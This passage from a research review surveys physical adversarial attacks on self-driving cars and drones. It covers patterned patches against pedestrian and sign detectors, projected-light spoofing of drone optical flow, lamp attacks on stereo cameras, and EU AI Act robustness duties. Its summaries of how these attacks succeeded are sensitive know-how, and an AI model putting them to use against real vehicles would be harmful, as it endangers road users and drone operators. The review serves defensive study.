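Small sizes are therefore far more common than large ones. In the approach from 30 to 5 metres described above, if a method draws poster widths evenly between 24 and 144 pixels, 86% of its samples fall in the nearer half of the drive. The redesigned attacks sampled each size s with probability proportional to 1/s², and only from the range in which the car still has to decide. The share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70% on average, with individual results from 10% to 100%.

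A published T-shirt pattern for attacking pedestrian detection, applied digitally to real video without any redesign, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. A redesigned version raised this to 82%.

The simulations dropped detections independently in each frame, which favours the car because real failures tend to cluster. If 60% of detections fail in long blocks, the car could lose a track that it would keep if the same failures were spread evenly. The study is best read as proof that a patch's effect on the detector can be much larger or smaller than its effect on the vehicle, not as evidence that vehicles are generally safe from patches.

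### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The same research group later tested four popular production car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented the cars and drove them at 5 mph past stop signs and speed limit signs in an empty rooftop car park. They used three published methods for hiding signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made each pattern using two public detectors.

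This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. In the other two, both involving the same car, the pattern hid the stop sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred their patterns between networks. However, with only three runs per combination, three failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% for that combination.

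The researchers found that three of the four cars store a detected sign by its location. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Those three still reacted as if the sign were there, and kept it in memory until they had passed the spot. An ordinary tracker usually drops a hidden object within three seconds.

This kind of memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose the approach has five independent stretches and the patch has a 50% chance of working in each. Hiding a sign requires the patch to work in all five, which happens 3% of the time, while making a false sign appear requires it to work in only one, which happens 97% of the time. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the published hiding attacks with this kind of memory, two that had succeeded in about half of the frames dropped to between 5% and 7%, even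 when the attacker had full access to the detector. One method for creating false signs succeeded 88% of the time.

The researchers suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on real cars. Their results don't fit that well, because the one car without the memory was never fooled, and the car that failed to see stop signs has it. Poor transfer to unknown software is at least as good an explanation.

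### What carries over to flow and stereo

The 6.7% success rate for sign attacks can't be used to estimate how often a striped poster would fool a stereo camera. A sign detector looks for a familiar shape in a single image, while a stereo network matches two images. The patterns designed for stereo also transfer between networks much better than the sign attacks transferred to cars.

Timing matters here too. DepthVanish and the merging texture are both hiding attacks, which make an obstacle look further away than it is. If the software stores obstacles, a single good estimate before the braking point can be enough to defeat them. In edited images, the striped patches with gaps distorted depth more at longer distances, which should help a hiding attack, but the PatchHunter-style patch lost most of its effect by 10 metres.

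Like attacks that create false signs, stereo attacks that make something look closer have the easier task, because even a brief error might make a car brake or put a phantom obstacle on a drone's map. Zhao and colleagues also made a texture of this kind, but they reported only its effect on depth, not on driving. Mapping software can also remove a phantom obstacle when later frames show free space, so the attacker's advantage depends on how quickly it does so.

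None of the studies covered here includes a comparable test of a printed patch against optical flow. The closest is Nemcovsky and colleagues' test on a simulated drone, whose odometry was already inaccurate without the patch.

### Drones and moving light

Real drones have failed because light created false motion, though their software was not a neural network. Many small drones hold their position using a camera that points at the ground. If the ground appears to slide, the drone moves to correct for the apparent drift. *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) exploited this on two consumer models, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter.

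Both used the Lucas-Kanade method, which solves the brightness equation of Horn and Schunck over a small window around each distinctive point. According to the 2021 survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, the projected light gives the drone's corner detector false points to follow. When the light moves to the right, the drone registers a drift to the left and flies right to correct it.

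*SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, reports that the attack used a laser and a projector, so it counts as an active-emitter attack. A print lying on the floor would not have this effect because its points move exactly as the ground does. On a plain floor, they might even help the drone stay in place.

Davidson and colleagues also proposed a defence based on RANSAC, a method that repeatedly estimates the motion from a few random points and keeps the estimate that fits the most points. This should discard false points if they are a minority, but over a plain floor the projected points could easily outnumber the real ones.

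In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks...*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on ORB-SLAM3, a mapping system that also works without neural networks. They pointed a stationary camera at a screen showing moving black-and-white noise. After 30 seconds, the system estimated that the camera had moved by up to 125 metres in simulation and 252 metres with a real camera. In simulation, the effect became much weaker or unreliable when the screen filled less than about half of the view.

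They then used these estimates to steer a simulated drone as it flew towards a large screen in a warehouse. Its height was off by about 70 metres. The planned height was only 3 metres, so a real drone would have crashed before the error grew that large. The simulated drone relied on the camera alone for its position, and Ebine and colleagues recommend adding an inertial sensor or lidar. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation directly, so it could help detect false motion estimates from the camera.

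The most complete demonstration on a stereo product also uses light. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two lamps at a stereo camera so that a different lamp looked brighter in each view. The matching software matched the two bright spots as one object and calculated a false distance. Reflections inside the lenses produced a similar error. The attack worked on two stereo cameras, a ZED and a RealSense D415, and on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone, from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day.

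The drone stopped abruptly or drifted away from an obstacle that did not exist. Its obstacle avoidance takes priority over the pilot's commands, so the pilot could not fly on. All four steps of the chain succeeded on a commercial product. The false object appeared close, which is the easier direction for an attacker, but the attack still required someone to keep two lamps aimed at a moving drone.

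There is less evidence for printed patterns at this stage. DepthVanish disturbed the depth map of a RealSense camera, but no vehicle acted on the disturbed map. Xie and colleagues used patterned umbrellas to draw commercial drones closer, but the umbrellas fooled a tracker rather than optical flow or stereo depth.

### Which products use learned matching

The risk from patches against flow and stereo networks depends on how many products contain such networks, but manufacturers publish few details. Zhao and colleagues write that driving systems increasingly use stereo matching. To show industry interest, they cite the home pages of Baidu's Apollo, Waymo and Mobileye, which is weak support.

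The clearest case is the ZED camera, which Stereolabs sells for robotics, augmented reality and 3D mapping. The company's *Depth Modes* page describes several settings that compute depth from stereo images with neural networks. When it announced one of them, Stereolabs said it had trained a convolutional network on stereo images to improve feature extraction, matching and cost aggregation. PatchHunter attacked these same steps in academic networks. None of the printed patterns in the physical tests above were tried on this camera, so it would be an obvious one to test next.

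Drones are another likely target. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2021 that almost all high-end models had stereo cameras. Skydio states that its X2 drone uses six paired navigation cameras to perceive depth and maintain a 3D map, and that it can navigate without GPS. In conference slides, Skydio (2020) presented learned depth estimation and described adding artificial suns to training images to help it cope with glare. Such training might help against attacks that use lamps, but it has no obvious effect on those that use repeating patterns.

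Stereo cameras are common in some car brands, and Subaru's EyeSight safety system uses them, but the matching between the two images may not be learned. According to JSAE's *Next-generation advanced driver assistance technology combining stereo camera recognition and AI* (2026), an exhibition page by Subaru and the chip maker AMD, the next version of EyeSight will apply AI to the cloud of 3D points that the stereo camera produces, so the network comes after the matching. A repeating pattern could still corrupt the points, whatever method computes them. Automotive World reports that Subaru plans to introduce the system in the second half of the 2020s. AMD (2023) also announced a stereo camera from the supplier Hitachi Astemo for adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, which processes single images as well as pairs.

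Mobileye (2021), a large supplier of driver assistance, described a test system that builds a 3D map by combining views from 11 cameras facing different directions, without radar or lidar. The consultancy VSI Labs (2019) listed combining camera views as one of four ways in which the company estimates distance. The others use a vehicle's position on the road surface, a network that estimates range from an object's appearance, and a stored map. The system would therefore have three other estimates to compare with a false match, although all but the map rely on the same cameras. Mobileye says that nearly 300,000 consumer vehicles have SuperVision, its 11-camera product, but they may not all use the same four methods.

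One reason to keep classical matching is that it needs less computation than a neural network. A vendor's slides from the 2022 Hot Chips conference list 127 billion operations for classical matching on a five-megapixel stereo pair and 9,604 billion for PSMNet, about 76 times as many. PSMNet is an old and heavy network, so the gap is smaller for newer designs. Some makers offer both classical and neural methods. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *Enhancing Bumblebee X Stereo Depth Estimation with Deep Learning Techniques* describes a network that cleans up a classical depth map and other networks that replace the classical method entirely.

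It is much less clear which vehicles or drones run a learned optical flow network. The drones in the study by Davidson and colleagues did not use one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends optical flow as a check for manipulated video, alongside a comparison of camera and lidar data. A patch that corrupts the flow could weaken the optical flow check, so the choice of flow network would matter there too.

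### Misuse and the legal duty

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here, so the results don't show how often anyone attempts them on a road. Real attacks might also be hard to recognise, because a sudden stop caused by a poster looks like any other false alarm unless the vehicle stores its camera images.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "adversarial examples", which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no maximum failure rate. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as some biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

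Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. Whether a carmaker must test a stereo camera against patches will therefore depend on what the Commission adds.
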